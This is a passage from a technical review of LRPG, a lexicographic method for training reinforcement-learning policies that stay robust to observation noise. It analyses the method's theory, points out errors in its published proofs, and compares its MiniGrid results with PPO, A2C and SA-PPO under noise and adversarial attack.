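The epigraph form, which Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues proposed as a remedy, avoids adding gradients. For robust training with a nominal constraint, the program guesses a robustness level $y$ and looks for a policy that maximises

$$\min\big(K(\pi) - y,\ \ J(\pi) - J_{\text{best}} + \varepsilon\big)$$

If the result is at least zero, some near-optimal policy reaches level $y$, and the program tries a higher level. Otherwise it tries a lower level. Each policy update follows the gradient of whichever requirement is furthest from being met. This reformulation is exact, so it has no duality gap. It gives the correct answer for the two floors, about 0.11.

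In tests with five constraints, the epigraph method found policies that met the constraints at low cost in all three settings, while the Lagrangian method failed in some. However, the epigraph method's claimed guarantee was wrong. An erratum withdraws the theorem that every stationary point of the inner problem is optimal, along with the main result, which depended on it. The proof overlooked that when two requirements tie, their gradients can cancel, which is the error about averaged gradients described earlier. The erratum does not mention the Lagrangian trap, which has a separate proof.

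When nominal return is the constraint, how much this theory helps depends on what the designer maximises second. The table assumes a positive tolerance. The positive results on gradient training also assume that the policy is tabular and that runs can start in any state.

| Second objective | Duality gap | Gradient training on the Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Another expected reward in the training task, such as low control effort | Zero | Reaches the global optimum for a fixed multiplier |
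| Worst-case return when only the rewards are uncertain | Zero | Reaches the global optimum for a fixed multiplier |
| Return under changed dynamics | Can be large | Can be trapped |
| Return under false readings | Theorem does not apply | No general guarantee |

The second row follows because adding the nominal reward to each reward the adversary might choose leaves a problem with one transition model and several reward functions. The epigraph method also regains its guarantee in the first two rows, under the conditions of Kitamura and colleagues' 2026 proof. False readings don't change the dynamics, but the nominal and disturbed policies visit states at different rates, so Paternain and colleagues' argument no longer holds. LRPG handles false readings, and its robustness objective compares action probabilities instead of adding up rewards, so it needs its own convergence theorem.

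## LRPG: finding robust policies within the near-optimal set

The lexicographic method does not specify the second objective. For LRPG, Jarne Ornia and colleagues wanted an objective that a program could minimise without knowing what noise the agent would face. They first worked out which policies lose no performance under noise.

### Four nested sets of policies

For a noise kernel $T$, they define four sets:

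- $\bar\Pi$ contains the constant policies, which have the same action probabilities in every state.
- $\Pi_T$ contains the fixed points of the kernel, meaning the policies that noise leaves unchanged, so that $\langle\pi,T\rangle = \pi$.
- $\Pi_D$ contains the policies whose noise disadvantage is zero in every state.
- $\Pi_0$ contains the maximally robust policies, whose regret is at most zero.

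The noise disadvantage is

$$D^\pi(x,T) = V^\pi(x) - \sum_u \langle\pi,T\rangle(x,u)\,Q^\pi(x,u)$$

This is what the agent loses if noise affects its choice only once, in state $x$. For the walkway robot with one false reading in a hundred, this loss is $100 - (0.99 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 1) = 0.99$ in either half.

The inclusion theorem states that each set contains the one before it:

$$\bar\Pi \subseteq \Pi_T \subseteq \Pi_D \subseteq \Pi_0$$

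A constant policy is a fixed point, as shown in the earlier proof that it has zero regret. A fixed point has zero noise disadvantage because the sum in the definition then averages the Q-values over the policy's own actions, giving $V^\pi(x)$.

To prove the last inclusion, let $G(x)$ be the value of the undisturbed policy in state $x$ minus the value of the disturbed one. If a single noisy action loses no value, any gap at $x$ must come from the states that follow, so $G(x)$ is $\gamma$ times the average gap at the next state. The largest gap is then at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the gap must be zero everywhere, and so must the regret.

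An exact relation between the two quantities follows from the formula that compared the optimal policy with the current one in the proof of gradient domination. With the disturbed policy in place of the optimal one, it becomes

$$\rho(\pi,T) = \sum_x d^{\langle\pi,T\rangle}(x)\,D^\pi(x,T)$$

The regret is the noise disadvantage summed over the states the agent visits under noise. The walkway robot spends about 50.25 discounted steps on the walkway before it falls, losing 0.99 at each step, which gives the regret of about 50 found earlier.

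All three inclusions can be strict. Suppose a robot always reads its position correctly but sometimes misreads its battery charge. Any policy that chooses actions from position alone is a fixed point of this noise, and most such policies aren't constant.

For the second inclusion, Jarne Ornia and colleagues give an example with two actions that are both optimal in every state. A policy that takes one action in half the states and the other in the rest changes under noise, but the change does not reduce its return.

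For the third, we change example A so that $u_1$ gives a reward of 10 in both states, and consider an agent that plays $u_1$ only when it reads $x_1$. If one reading in five is wrong, noise lowers the agent's expected reward by 2 in $x_1$ and raises it by 2 in $x_2$. The agent has zero regret but a nonzero noise disadvantage.

The difference between the sets depends on the reward function. If every step gives the same reward, all policies are maximally robust. Jarne Ornia and colleagues claim that every ergodic task, in which any policy keeps returning to every state, has some reward function for which only the fixed points are maximally robust. But they choose the reward function after the policy in their proof, so it doesn't show that one reward function works for all policies.

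The claim fails when there are three states and two actions, and the actions don't affect which state comes next. Regret is then a linear function of three action probabilities, so it is zero on at least a plane of policies. But a kernel that mixes all three states has only a line of fixed points.

### Which of the sets are convex

A set of policies is convex if averaging the action probabilities of any two members gives another member. An average of two constant policies is constant. An average of two fixed points is also a fixed point, because the order of applying the noise and averaging the policies doesn't affect the result. The other two sets may not be convex, because the Q-values change with the policy.

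A constructed example with two rooms shows this. In the first room, action $u_1$ leads to the second room and $u_2$ ends the run with a reward of 0.5. In the second room, $u_1$ earns 1 and $u_2$ earns nothing. The sensor reads the second room correctly but mistakes the first for the second with probability $s$. If the agent plays $u_1$ with probability $p$ when the sensor reads the first room and $q$ when it reads the second, its regret without discounting is $s(p-q)(q-0.5)$.

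With $p = 1$, the regret is zero at $q = 0.5$, where both actions in the first room have equal value, and at $q = 1$, where the policy is constant. It is $s/16$ at the midpoint, $q = 0.75$. The noise disadvantage in the first room equals the regret, so neither $\Pi_D$ nor $\Pi_0$ is convex here.

Fixed points are an easier target for gradient training because they form a convex set. If a policy stores separate probabilities for each state, the squared distance to that set has no local minimum outside it, so training that keeps reducing this distance can't get stuck.

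### A design kernel for unknown noise

The designer doesn't know the real noise kernel $T$, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues move the policy towards the fixed points of a design kernel $\tilde T$ instead. They choose $\tilde T$ so that its only fixed points are the constant policies. By the inclusion theorem, constant policies are fixed points of every kernel, so a policy that reaches a fixed point of $\tilde T$ has also reached a fixed point of $T$.

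With finitely many states, a kernel qualifies if repeated false readings can lead from any state to any other. For any action, there is a state where a fixed-point policy is most likely to choose it. The probability there is an average of the action's probabilities at the possible readings. None of these can be higher than the average, so they must all equal it. The same argument applies to those readings in turn and eventually reaches every state, so the action has the same probability everywhere.

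In his doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Control for Cooperation*, Jarne Ornia (2023) gives a similar condition for continuous states and notes that added Gaussian or uniform noise satisfies it.

Because LRPG is designed without information about the real noise, it aims at policies that ignore the sensor altogether. The robot that misreads only its battery charge could steer by position and be perfectly robust, but a design kernel that also falsifies position pushes it away from that policy. Only the tolerance prevents LRPG from reaching a constant policy, so a tolerance that is too large does more harm here than in a method that uses the real noise.

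Getting closer to the constant policies also guarantees less than reaching them. If a policy moves in a straight line towards a constant policy, its distance to the fixed points of $T$ never increases, because the fixed points form a convex set that contains the constant policy. LRPG instead moves the policy in each state towards its behaviour in neighbouring readings, and on the way it can make a position-only policy depend on the battery reading.

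The choice of design kernel can also change the result completely. In the dissertation, Jarne Ornia describes a task with two optimal policies that never choose the same action. A small change to the design kernel may move LRPG's result from near one policy to near the other. If the method works as intended, both results have a nominal return within the tolerance, but no general bound limits how much the resulting policies differ.

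### The squared-difference objective

LRPG's second objective measures how much the design kernel changes the policy:

$$K_{\tilde T}(\pi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \mu_\pi(x) \sum_u \big(\pi(x,u) - \langle\pi,\tilde T\rangle(x,u)\big)^2$$

The weight $\mu_\pi(x)$ is the long-run share of time the agent spends in state $x$. If every weight is positive, the objective is zero only for fixed points of $\tilde T$.

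This formula does not include reward, so with a design kernel that swaps the state one time in five, it equals $0.04(p-q)^2$ in examples A, B and C, although a false reading loses the agent far more reward in C than in A. Squaring the difference does avoid one fault of minimising regret, since regret could fall below zero in example A when the agent gave up reward without any benefit. The lowest possible value of $K_{\tilde T}$ is zero, and "always $u_1$" already attains it.

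Since the objective doesn't measure reward under noise, lowering it can lower that reward too, as it does in example B.

Computing the exact gradient would require averaging the policy over all possible false readings. LRPG instead draws one reading $y$ from $\tilde T(\cdot \mid x)$ for each visited state $x$ and moves the parameters against

$$g(x,y) = \sum_u \big(\pi_\theta(x,u) - \pi_\theta(y,u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x,u)$$

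This moves the action probabilities at the true state towards those at the false reading. Suppose the walkway robot's policy is a table, and the robot always steers right in the left half and left in the right half. If the robot is in the left half and the program draws the right half as the false reading, a step of size 0.1 lowers the probability of steering right in the left half from 1 to 0.9.

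Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that $g$ is only a pseudo-gradient. It treats the policy's behaviour at $y$ as a fixed target, although changing the parameters may change that behaviour. It also leaves out the policy's effect on how often the agent visits each state.

### The algorithm

LRPG repeats six steps:

1. The agent observes its true state $x$ and acts. The simulator returns a reward and the next state.
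2. The program draws a false reading $y$ from the design kernel and compares the policy's action probabilities at $x$ and $y$.
3. If the nominal return hasn't yet converged, the program overwrites its estimate $\hat k$ of the best return with the current one.
4. It updates the critic, if the algorithm uses one.
5. It updates the policy by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + (\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2)\nabla J - \beta_2\,g(x,y)$.
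6. It adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ according to whether the return is below or above $\hat k - \varepsilon$.

The last two steps are the lexicographic update of Skalse and colleagues, with $-g$ as the gradient of the second objective. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call LRPG a meta-algorithm because the gradient of $J$ can come from A2C, PPO or another policy gradient method.

The LRPG agent never acts on a false reading during training, so the robustness step needs only one more evaluation of the policy and no extra simulator steps. SA-PPO also compares action probabilities without acting on false readings, but it searches for the reading that changes them most. An agent trained with noisy readings experiences the falls they cause, whereas LRPG's robustness term reflects only that the robot would have steered differently.

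### The theorem and two errors in its notation

Jarne Ornia and colleagues' convergence theorem has three conditions. Under every policy, the system must eventually be able to reach any state from any other, without being locked into a fixed cycle. The design kernel must have only constant fixed points. The reward algorithm, run alone, must converge to a local or global optimum $\theta^*$.

They conclude that LRPG then converges, with probability 1, to parameters that minimise $K_{\tilde T}$ while keeping the nominal return within the tolerance of the best. If $\theta^*$ is only a local optimum, this holds within a neighbourhood of $\theta^*$.

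The published formula doesn't express the tolerance correctly. With $K_1$ for nominal return and $K_1^*$ for its best value, the proceedings, the earlier version and the dissertation all print

$$K_1^* \ge K_1(\theta) - \varepsilon$$

Every policy satisfies this, because no return exceeds the best one. A walkway robot that steers by coin toss has a return of about 2, and 100 is certainly more than $2 - \varepsilon$. Read literally, the theorem would allow LRPG to end at that robot, whose $K_{\tilde T}$ is zero. The intended condition, which matches the problem that the authors set themselves, is

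$$K_1(\theta) \ge K_1^* - \varepsilon$$

The proceedings version also puts a minus sign in front of $K_{\tilde T}$ while still describing it as an objective to minimise. Minimising the negated version would favour the policies that noise changes most. The earlier version and the dissertation have no minus sign. The sign makes sense in the policy update, which maximises both objectives, but not in the theorem. Both errors are easy to correct, and neither affects the algorithm.

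### What the tabular proof covers

The theorem assumes that the reward algorithm converges, which nobody has proved for PPO with the networks common in robotics. The robustness step is proved only for policies that store each action probability separately.

In that case, one update changes the policy at $x$ to

$$\pi(x) - \alpha\big(\pi(x) - \pi(y)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The reading $y$ is random, but on average it moves $\pi(x)$ towards the disturbed policy at $x$. Applying the noise to two policies can't increase the largest difference between them, because averages differ by no more than the things averaged. A standard theorem on random updates with such an operator then guarantees convergence to a fixed point, provided that the agent keeps visiting every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

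Suppose there are two states and the kernel swaps them with probability 0.2. Updating both states then multiplies the gap $p - q$ by $1 - 0.4\alpha$ in expectation. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap halves in about 17 rounds.

A network shares parameters between states, so an update at $x$ also changes the policy at $y$. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that the pseudo-gradient will still lead to a local or global minimum, because convergence in the tabular case implies that it always has a positive inner product with the true gradient. But a sequence of updates can reach a minimum even if some of them increase the objective, and a tabular result doesn't determine what happens when states share parameters.

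A one-parameter policy, constructed for this report, shows that the pseudo-gradient can point in the wrong direction. The agent plays $u_1$ with probability $0.5 + \theta$ in state $x_1$ and $2\theta$ in state $x_2$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5. Both states occur equally often regardless of the agent's actions. The design kernel misreports $x_1$ 40% of the time and $x_2$ 10% of the time, so its only fixed points are constant policies.

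The objective is then $0.085(0.5-\theta)^2$. It is lowest at $\theta = 0.5$, where the agent always plays $u_1$, so training should raise $\theta$. The pseudo-gradient combines two opposing effects:

- In $x_1$, it lowers the probability of $u_1$ towards its value in $x_2$. The error rate is 0.4 and the probability changes at rate 1 with $\theta$, so this pushes $\theta$ down with strength 0.4.
- In $x_2$, it raises the probability of $u_1$. The error rate is 0.1 and the probability changes at rate 2, so this pushes $\theta$ up with strength 0.2.

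The downward push is stronger at every $\theta$ below 0.5. Training therefore lowers $\theta$ to 0, which gives the policy in this class that noise changes most.

Symmetric noise avoids the problem when the agent visits all states equally often. More generally, suppose that a visit to $x$ with a false reading of $y$ is exactly as common as a visit to $y$ with a false reading of $x$. With the visit frequencies held fixed, the average pseudo-gradient is then the exact gradient of

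$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{x,y} \mu(x)\,\tilde T(y \mid x) \sum_u \big(\pi(x,u) - \pi(y,u)\big)^2$$

This objective is also zero only for constant policies. Gaussian noise is symmetric, but a trained robot spends far more time in some states than in others, so the condition holds only approximately.

### Why adding two well-behaved objectives can go wrong

LRPG follows a weighted sum of the two objectives' gradients, so the proof has to cover the sum as well as each objective alone. It does this using invexity. A function is invex if each of its stationary points is a global minimum. Jarne Ornia and colleagues infer from the convergence results that both objectives are invex, at least locally, and state that any linear combination of them is invex too.

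This is false in general. The function

$$f(x) = \frac{x^2}{1+x^2}$$

has a single stationary point, its global minimum at 0. The shifted copy $f(x-10)$ has its only stationary point at 10. Both functions are therefore invex, but their sum has a stationary point at 5, where the two slopes cancel. This point is a local maximum with a value of about 1.92, while the sum is about 0.99 near 0 and near 10.

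Unequal weights can leave an algorithm stuck at a poor minimum. The sum $f(x) + 3f(x-10)$ is about 0.99 near $x = 10$, but it also has a local minimum close to $x = 0$ with a value of about 2.97. Gradient descent that starts at 0 stays near that minimum.

This can also happen with LRPG's own objectives. In the two-choice task used to explain coverage, ordinary policy gradient escapes from "always B" when a tenth of the runs start in each of the two later states, because the agent first learns to choose A after A.

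Suppose we now add a heavily weighted robustness term with a design kernel that confuses all three states. Once the agent becomes slightly more likely to choose A after A, its behaviour differs between states and the robustness term pushes it back. Training settles close to "always B", where the average return is about 0.45, even though "always A" earns 0.9 and is just as unaffected by noise.

The term is most likely to dominate when rewards are sparse, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by switching the term on only after a third of training. Starting from a good policy should make the problem less likely, but it doesn't fix the proof.

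The objection doesn't apply to tasks like examples A to C. Their actions don't affect which state comes next, so for a tabular policy the nominal return is linear in the action probabilities and $K_{\tilde T}$ is convex. If a weighted sum rewards the nominal return and penalises $K_{\tilde T}$, every local maximum is therefore global. The difficulty arises when actions affect later states, as they do in nearly all robot control.

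### Does the lexicographic theorem apply?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues finish their proof by applying Skalse and colleagues' convergence theorem for ranked objectives. That theorem assumes "the same form of objective function" at every level, with one bounded reward function for each. For example, every level might use the A2C objective, with a reward for safety at one level and a reward for speed at another.

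LRPG's second objective, the robustness term, compares the policy's own probabilities in different states, so its value for the same state and action changes as the policy changes, whereas a reward function assigns a fixed number to a state, an action and the next state. The update for the robustness term also isn't the gradient of $K_{\tilde T}$. The assumption that A2C or PPO converges on rewards therefore doesn't apply to this objective, and the separate tabular proof covers it only when the policy is trained without reward.

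In the earlier version, Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that their two objectives are "not of the same form" and rely on invexity to deal with this difference. The proceedings version omits this remark and applies the theorem directly. Since sums of invex functions need not be invex, neither version proves that LRPG finds the most robust policy in the near-optimal set.

The limit on lost reward is better justified, because it comes from the multiplier. While the return stays below $\hat k - \varepsilon$, the multiplier keeps rising, so it can settle only once the policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return found. This argument doesn't require invexity, but it does require training to converge, and the multiplier may oscillate instead, as it did in example C.

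### How close is close enough?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues add a corollary for noise that the designer didn't foresee. If the trained policy is at a total variation distance $a$ from the nearest constant policy, then it is at most $a$ from the nearest fixed point of $T$, whatever the actual noise kernel $T$ is. This follows from the inclusion theorem, since every constant policy is a fixed point of $T$.

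The corollary limits a distance between policies, not a loss of reward. The argument with two copies of the robot that justified SA-PPO's penalty also gives a bound on regret. Let $h$ be the largest total variation distance between the policy and its disturbed version in any state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the copies' rewards differ by at most 1 per step instead of $2R_{\max}$, so

$$\rho(\pi,T) \le \frac{h}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

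At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is $10{,}000h$. Regret cannot exceed 100 with these rewards, so the bound is informative only if $h$ is below 0.01. The walkway robot with one false reading in a hundred has $h = 0.01$, which gives a bound of 100, while its actual regret is about 50.

To use the corollary, a designer must also convert $a$ into $h$. If a policy is within $a$ of a constant policy in every state, its disturbed version is too, so the two are at most $2a$ apart. Without knowing more about the noise, the designer therefore needs $a$ to be below 0.005 for the bound to be informative.

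A near-optimal policy that needs its sensor can't be that close to a constant one. Suppose the walkway robot steers correctly with the same probability in both halves. Its nominal return stays at 95 or more only if that probability is at least 0.9995. The nearest constant policy is a coin toss, about 0.4995 away. Every policy with two actions is within 0.5 of a coin toss, so the corollary guarantees almost nothing for this robot, and is useful only if an almost constant policy can solve the task.

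### Minimising the noise disadvantage instead

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also try an objective that takes reward into account:

$$K_D(\pi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \mu_\pi(x)\,D^\pi(x,T)^2$$

It aims at the larger set $\Pi_D$, so the policy may still react to its sensor wherever a wrong reaction does not lower the return. The researchers expected this to make the agent robust while keeping it closer to the optimum. Computing $D$ requires an estimate of the Q-function, so they modified A2C's critic to provide one.

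With one reading in five wrong, the two objectives compare as follows in the earlier examples, where $d = p - q$:

| Example | Squared difference | Noise disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.04d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| B | $0.04d^2$ | $2d^2$ |
| C | $0.04d^2$ | $33.7d^2$ |

In any one of these small tasks, both objectives lead to the smallest $|d|$ that the tolerance allows. They can differ in a task that contains several such situations. The squared difference penalises a change of behaviour equally in all of them, whereas the noise disadvantage favours using up the tolerance where a wrong reading loses a lot of reward, as in example C.

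However, a policy with zero disadvantage under the design kernel may not have zero disadvantage under the real noise. The disadvantage is an average over possible readings, so a gain from one false reading can cancel a loss from another, and the two may no longer cancel under a kernel with different probabilities. This can happen with a near-optimal policy but not with an optimal one, because no false reading can improve on an optimal policy. If an optimal policy's average loss is zero, every reading that the design kernel can produce must therefore lead to an optimal action, and the disadvantage stays zero under any real kernel that produces only those readings.

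Jarne Ornia and colleagues have no convergence proof for this objective, even for tabular policies. The argument about averaging doesn't apply, because the Q-values change whenever the policy does and $\Pi_D$ may not be convex. If the critic is inaccurate, the program may also treat a dangerous change of action as harmless.

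## LRPG and SA-PPO compared on grid and control tasks

LRPG has no proven guarantees when used with a neural network, so the evidence for using it that way comes from experiments. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested it on three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. They built versions of LRPG on PPO and A2C, and compared them with ordinary PPO and A2C and with SA-PPO, which penalises a policy for changing its actions under the worst small change in its observations.

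### Three grids where one mistake can end the run

In LavaGap and LavaCrossing, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a target without stepping into lava. In DynamicObstacles, it must reach its target while avoiding moving obstacles, and it receives a penalty for hitting one. One wrong action often ends the run with no reward or a negative one.

The agent sees a seven-by-seven square of cells in front of it. Three numbers describe each cell's contents, so a full reading has 147 numbers. The LavaGap grid fits in this view, but in the other two tasks the agent sees only part of its surroundings. LRPG's theory assumes that a noise-free reading shows the full state, so it doesn't cover these two tasks even without added noise.

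Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, for a million steps on the lava tasks and 800,000 on DynamicObstacles. They tuned ordinary PPO and A2C with a quick search and reused those settings for LRPG. Each score is the average for the method's median agent over 50 test runs according to the proceedings, or 100 according to the earlier version, although the two versions report identical scores. The median describes a typical agent, but four of the ten could have failed completely without pulling it down to their level.

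### The noise and the attacks

MiniGrid uses whole numbers from 0 to 9 to represent the contents of a cell, such as empty space, lava or the goal. Noise smaller than 0.5 would rarely make one number look like another, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues used large disturbances. Their uniform noise shifts each number by up to 2 in either direction, or 1.5 in LavaCrossing. Their Gaussian noise has a mean of 0 and a second parameter of 0.5.

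The uniform noise is a harsher test than the Gaussian noise. Uniform noise of up to 2 moves three quarters of the numbers by more than 0.5. The Gaussian noise moves about a third of them that far if 0.5 is its standard deviation, and about half if 0.5 is its variance. Both kinds serve as design kernels in training and as disturbances in the tests.

The attacks follow Zhang and colleagues' 2021 work on learned adversaries. Jarne Ornia and colleagues mention two attack settings in the proceedings but report scores for only one.

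An attack can do far more damage than random noise of the same size, so a policy that copes well with noisy readings can still fail under attack. Suppose a network adds up all 147 numbers to choose an action. Independent uniform noise of up to 2 typically shifts the total by about 14, because most of the errors cancel. An attacker who raises every number by 2 shifts it by 294.

### LRPG leads under noise, SA-PPO under attack

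The table gives the scores for the methods built on PPO. "Uniform" and "Gaussian" in the column headings refer to LRPG's design kernel.

| Task | Test condition | PPO | LRPG, uniform | LRPG, Gaussian | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | Undisturbed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LavaGap | Uniform noise | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaGap | Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
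| LavaGap | Attack | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing | Undisturbed | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing | Uniform noise | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| LavaCrossing | Gaussian noise | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| LavaCrossing | Attack | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| DynamicObstacles | Undisturbed | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DynamicObstacles | Uniform noise | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
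| DynamicObstacles | Gaussian noise | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| DynamicObstacles | Attack | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

LRPG with uniform design noise has or ties for the best score under both kinds of random noise in every task. In LavaGap, its score drops measurably only under the attack. Similarly, the robust policy in example A kept its full reward under noise.

SA-PPO scores highest under attack in every task. Its lead is large in LavaCrossing (0.82 ± 0.07 against 0.50 ± 0.17) but too small to mean much in DynamicObstacles (0.55 ± 0.17 against 0.51 ± 0.23). Each method does best against the type of disturbance it trained on, which is random for LRPG and worst-case for SA-PPO.

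On LavaCrossing, LRPG is 0.28 ahead of SA-PPO under uniform noise and 0.32 behind it under attack. These differences are large, although Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe LRPG's robustness as similar to that of recent methods.

The choice of design kernel matters most under attack. On LavaGap, the policy trained with uniform design noise scores 0.71 under attack and the one trained with Gaussian noise scores 0.21, although the two are almost equal in the other three conditions. In his dissertation, Jarne Ornia says LRPG's main shortcoming is that the designer has to choose this kernel. He considers uniform noise sensible when the designer knows nothing about the real disturbance, but accepts that someone could argue for adversarial noise instead.

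### The same method does worse with A2C

LRPG helps less when A2C supplies the reward gradient. The last column uses the noise disadvantage, the alternative objective that takes reward into account.

| Task | Test condition | A2C | LRPG, uniform | LRPG, Gaussian | LRPG, noise disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | Undisturbed | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| LavaGap | Uniform noise | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
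| LavaGap | Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| LavaGap | Attack | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| LavaCrossing | Undisturbed | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| LavaCrossing | Uniform noise | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| LavaCrossing | Gaussian noise | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing | Attack | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| DynamicObstacles | Undisturbed | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
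| DynamicObstacles | Uniform noise | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| DynamicObstacles | Gaussian noise | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| DynamicObstacles | Attack | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.53 | −0.51 |

LRPG still improves every score under random noise. But under attack on LavaCrossing, all four A2C versions score close to zero, while LRPG on PPO with the same uniform kernel scores 0.50. The robustness term alone therefore doesn't determine how well a policy resists an attack. PPO may do better because it passes over each batch ten times, which gives the robustness term more updates, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues didn't test this.

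They conclude that the noise disadvantage balances robustness and reward better. Its scores without disturbance are the best or equal best in all three tasks, which fits their expectation that it would keep agents closer to the optimum. The evidence on robustness is weaker. The clear gains under noise come from DynamicObstacles, where the score of 0.56 has a spread of 0.27, and on LavaGap under attack the noise disadvantage does worse than both versions of the simpler objective.

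### How fair was the comparison?

LRPG had an advantage under random noise because it trained on the same kinds of noise that it was tested on. But each LRPG policy was also tested on the noise kernel it hadn't trained on, and in all six such tests with PPO, LRPG still scored higher than SA-PPO. On LavaCrossing, for example, the policy trained with Gaussian design noise scored 0.89 under uniform noise, compared with 0.64 for SA-PPO. Both kernels, however, add independent errors to every number in the reading. A camera with one dead region, or a sensor that repeats an old reading, would be a tougher test of the claim that LRPG can handle unknown noise.

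SA-PPO had a different advantage. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found no guidance on its penalty weight for tasks with discrete actions, so they tried 0.1, 1 and 2 and reported the best result for each table entry. An SA-PPO column may therefore combine results from several policies, whereas an engineer has to pick one before knowing what disturbances it will face. If the attacked scores were selected the same way, the undisturbed score of 0.88 on LavaCrossing and the attacked score of 0.82 could come from agents trained with different weights.

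The range of weights may also have hurt SA-PPO's results. Zhang and colleagues had tried weights as low as 0.003 when tuning it for robot control, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues noticed that larger weights sometimes destabilised learning. A weight below 0.1 might have kept more of the undisturbed score on LavaCrossing, perhaps with less protection against attack.

The most important omission is PPO trained on readings drawn from the design kernel. This is domain randomisation applied to observations, and it uses the same information as LRPG. Without it, the tables can't show whether ranking reward above robustness works better than training with noise.

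The scores limit how far a noise-trained agent could beat LRPG, because no policy earns more under noise than the best policy earns without it. If ordinary PPO came close to the best undisturbed scores, an agent trained on uniform noise could not beat LRPG on LavaGap, and could beat it by at most about 0.03 on LavaCrossing and 0.14 on DynamicObstacles. It could also do worse than LRPG on any of the tasks, since an agent that acts on false readings may rarely reach the target and so learn little.

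### Why the robustness term had to wait

Jarne Ornia and colleagues added the robustness term only after the first third of training because many runs that used it from the start converged to constant policies that never solved the task.

Ranking the objectives can't prevent this when rewards are sparse. Until the agent first reaches the target, its reward gradient and the best return it has found are both practically zero, so even a policy that always turns left satisfies a constraint based on that return. But the robustness gradient isn't zero, because a randomly initialised network responds differently to different readings. This gradient pulls the policy towards constant behaviour, and an agent that always does the same thing is unlikely to find the target later. The PPO settings included no entropy bonus, which made recovery even harder.

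Starting late solves the problem if the agent has learned the task by then. The designer must guess how long that will take, and an agent that is still learning when the term switches on may collapse as before. The delay may also affect the comparison with SA-PPO. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe it as part of LRPG's set-up, and say that SA-PPO otherwise kept PPO's settings. If SA-PPO's penalty was active from the first step, it had the problem that the delay was meant to remove for LRPG.

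### A tolerance of 99%?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues set the tolerance to $\varepsilon = 0.99\,\hat k$, where $\hat k$ is the estimated best return. LRPG requires the nominal return to stay above $\hat k - \varepsilon$, which here is $0.01\,\hat k$. Read literally, this setting lets a policy lose almost 99% of the estimated best return. If that best return is 0.95, an agent that earns 0.01 would still count as near-optimal.

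They explain the choice as a way to deviate as little as possible from the main objective, so they almost certainly meant to keep 99% of the return, which corresponds to a tolerance of $0.01\,\hat k$. Elsewhere they give $0.9\,\hat k$ as another example of a tolerance, which suggests that they were thinking of the share of return to keep.

If the program used the literal value, the multiplier had almost no effect, because it started at zero and would rise only if the return fell below 1% of the best. The initial weights were 2 for reward and 1 for robustness. If they stayed unchanged, LRPG was in effect a penalty method with a fixed weight of one half on robustness.

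Even the intended tolerance may have had little influence, because the multiplier's learning rate was only 0.001. Suppose the program adjusts the multiplier once per batch, and each batch contains 256 steps from each of eight parallel copies of the task. About 325 batches would then remain after the first third of training on a lava task. If the return stayed 0.01 below the threshold throughout, the multiplier would rise to about 0.003, and the weight on reward would go from 2 to 2.003. The program would have to adjust the multiplier hundreds of times per batch to change that weight substantially.

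The undisturbed scores don't show whether LRPG met a 1% allowance. Compared with ordinary PPO, LRPG stays within 1% on LavaGap and DynamicObstacles but loses about 2% on LavaCrossing with either kernel. With A2C and the squared-difference objective, it loses 2% to 3% on DynamicObstacles. These gaps are small compared with the spread in scores. On LavaCrossing, ordinary PPO scores 0.95 ± 0.023 and LRPG with uniform design noise scores 0.93 ± 0.050. A 1% allowance is also about as large as the rounding in the table. The constraint limits each agent's loss relative to its own best return, whereas these comparisons use the median of ten other agents.

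Without disturbances, LRPG kept most of its reward, losing at most 0.03 on any grid test. SA-PPO lost 0.07 on LavaCrossing even with the best of three weights. LRPG's small losses aren't evidence that the tolerance worked, because they could equally mean that robustness requires little loss of reward in these tasks, or that a fixed weight of one half happened to suit them.

### Control tasks and a test at Delft

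Jarne Ornia and colleagues also mention tests on continuous control tasks and an implementation with SAC, an off-policy actor-critic method. The proceedings paper gives no scores for these and refers readers to an extended version. Jarne Ornia's dissertation reports results on the same three grid tasks under random noise, but not on the attacks or continuous control, so the results in both publications come only from small grids.

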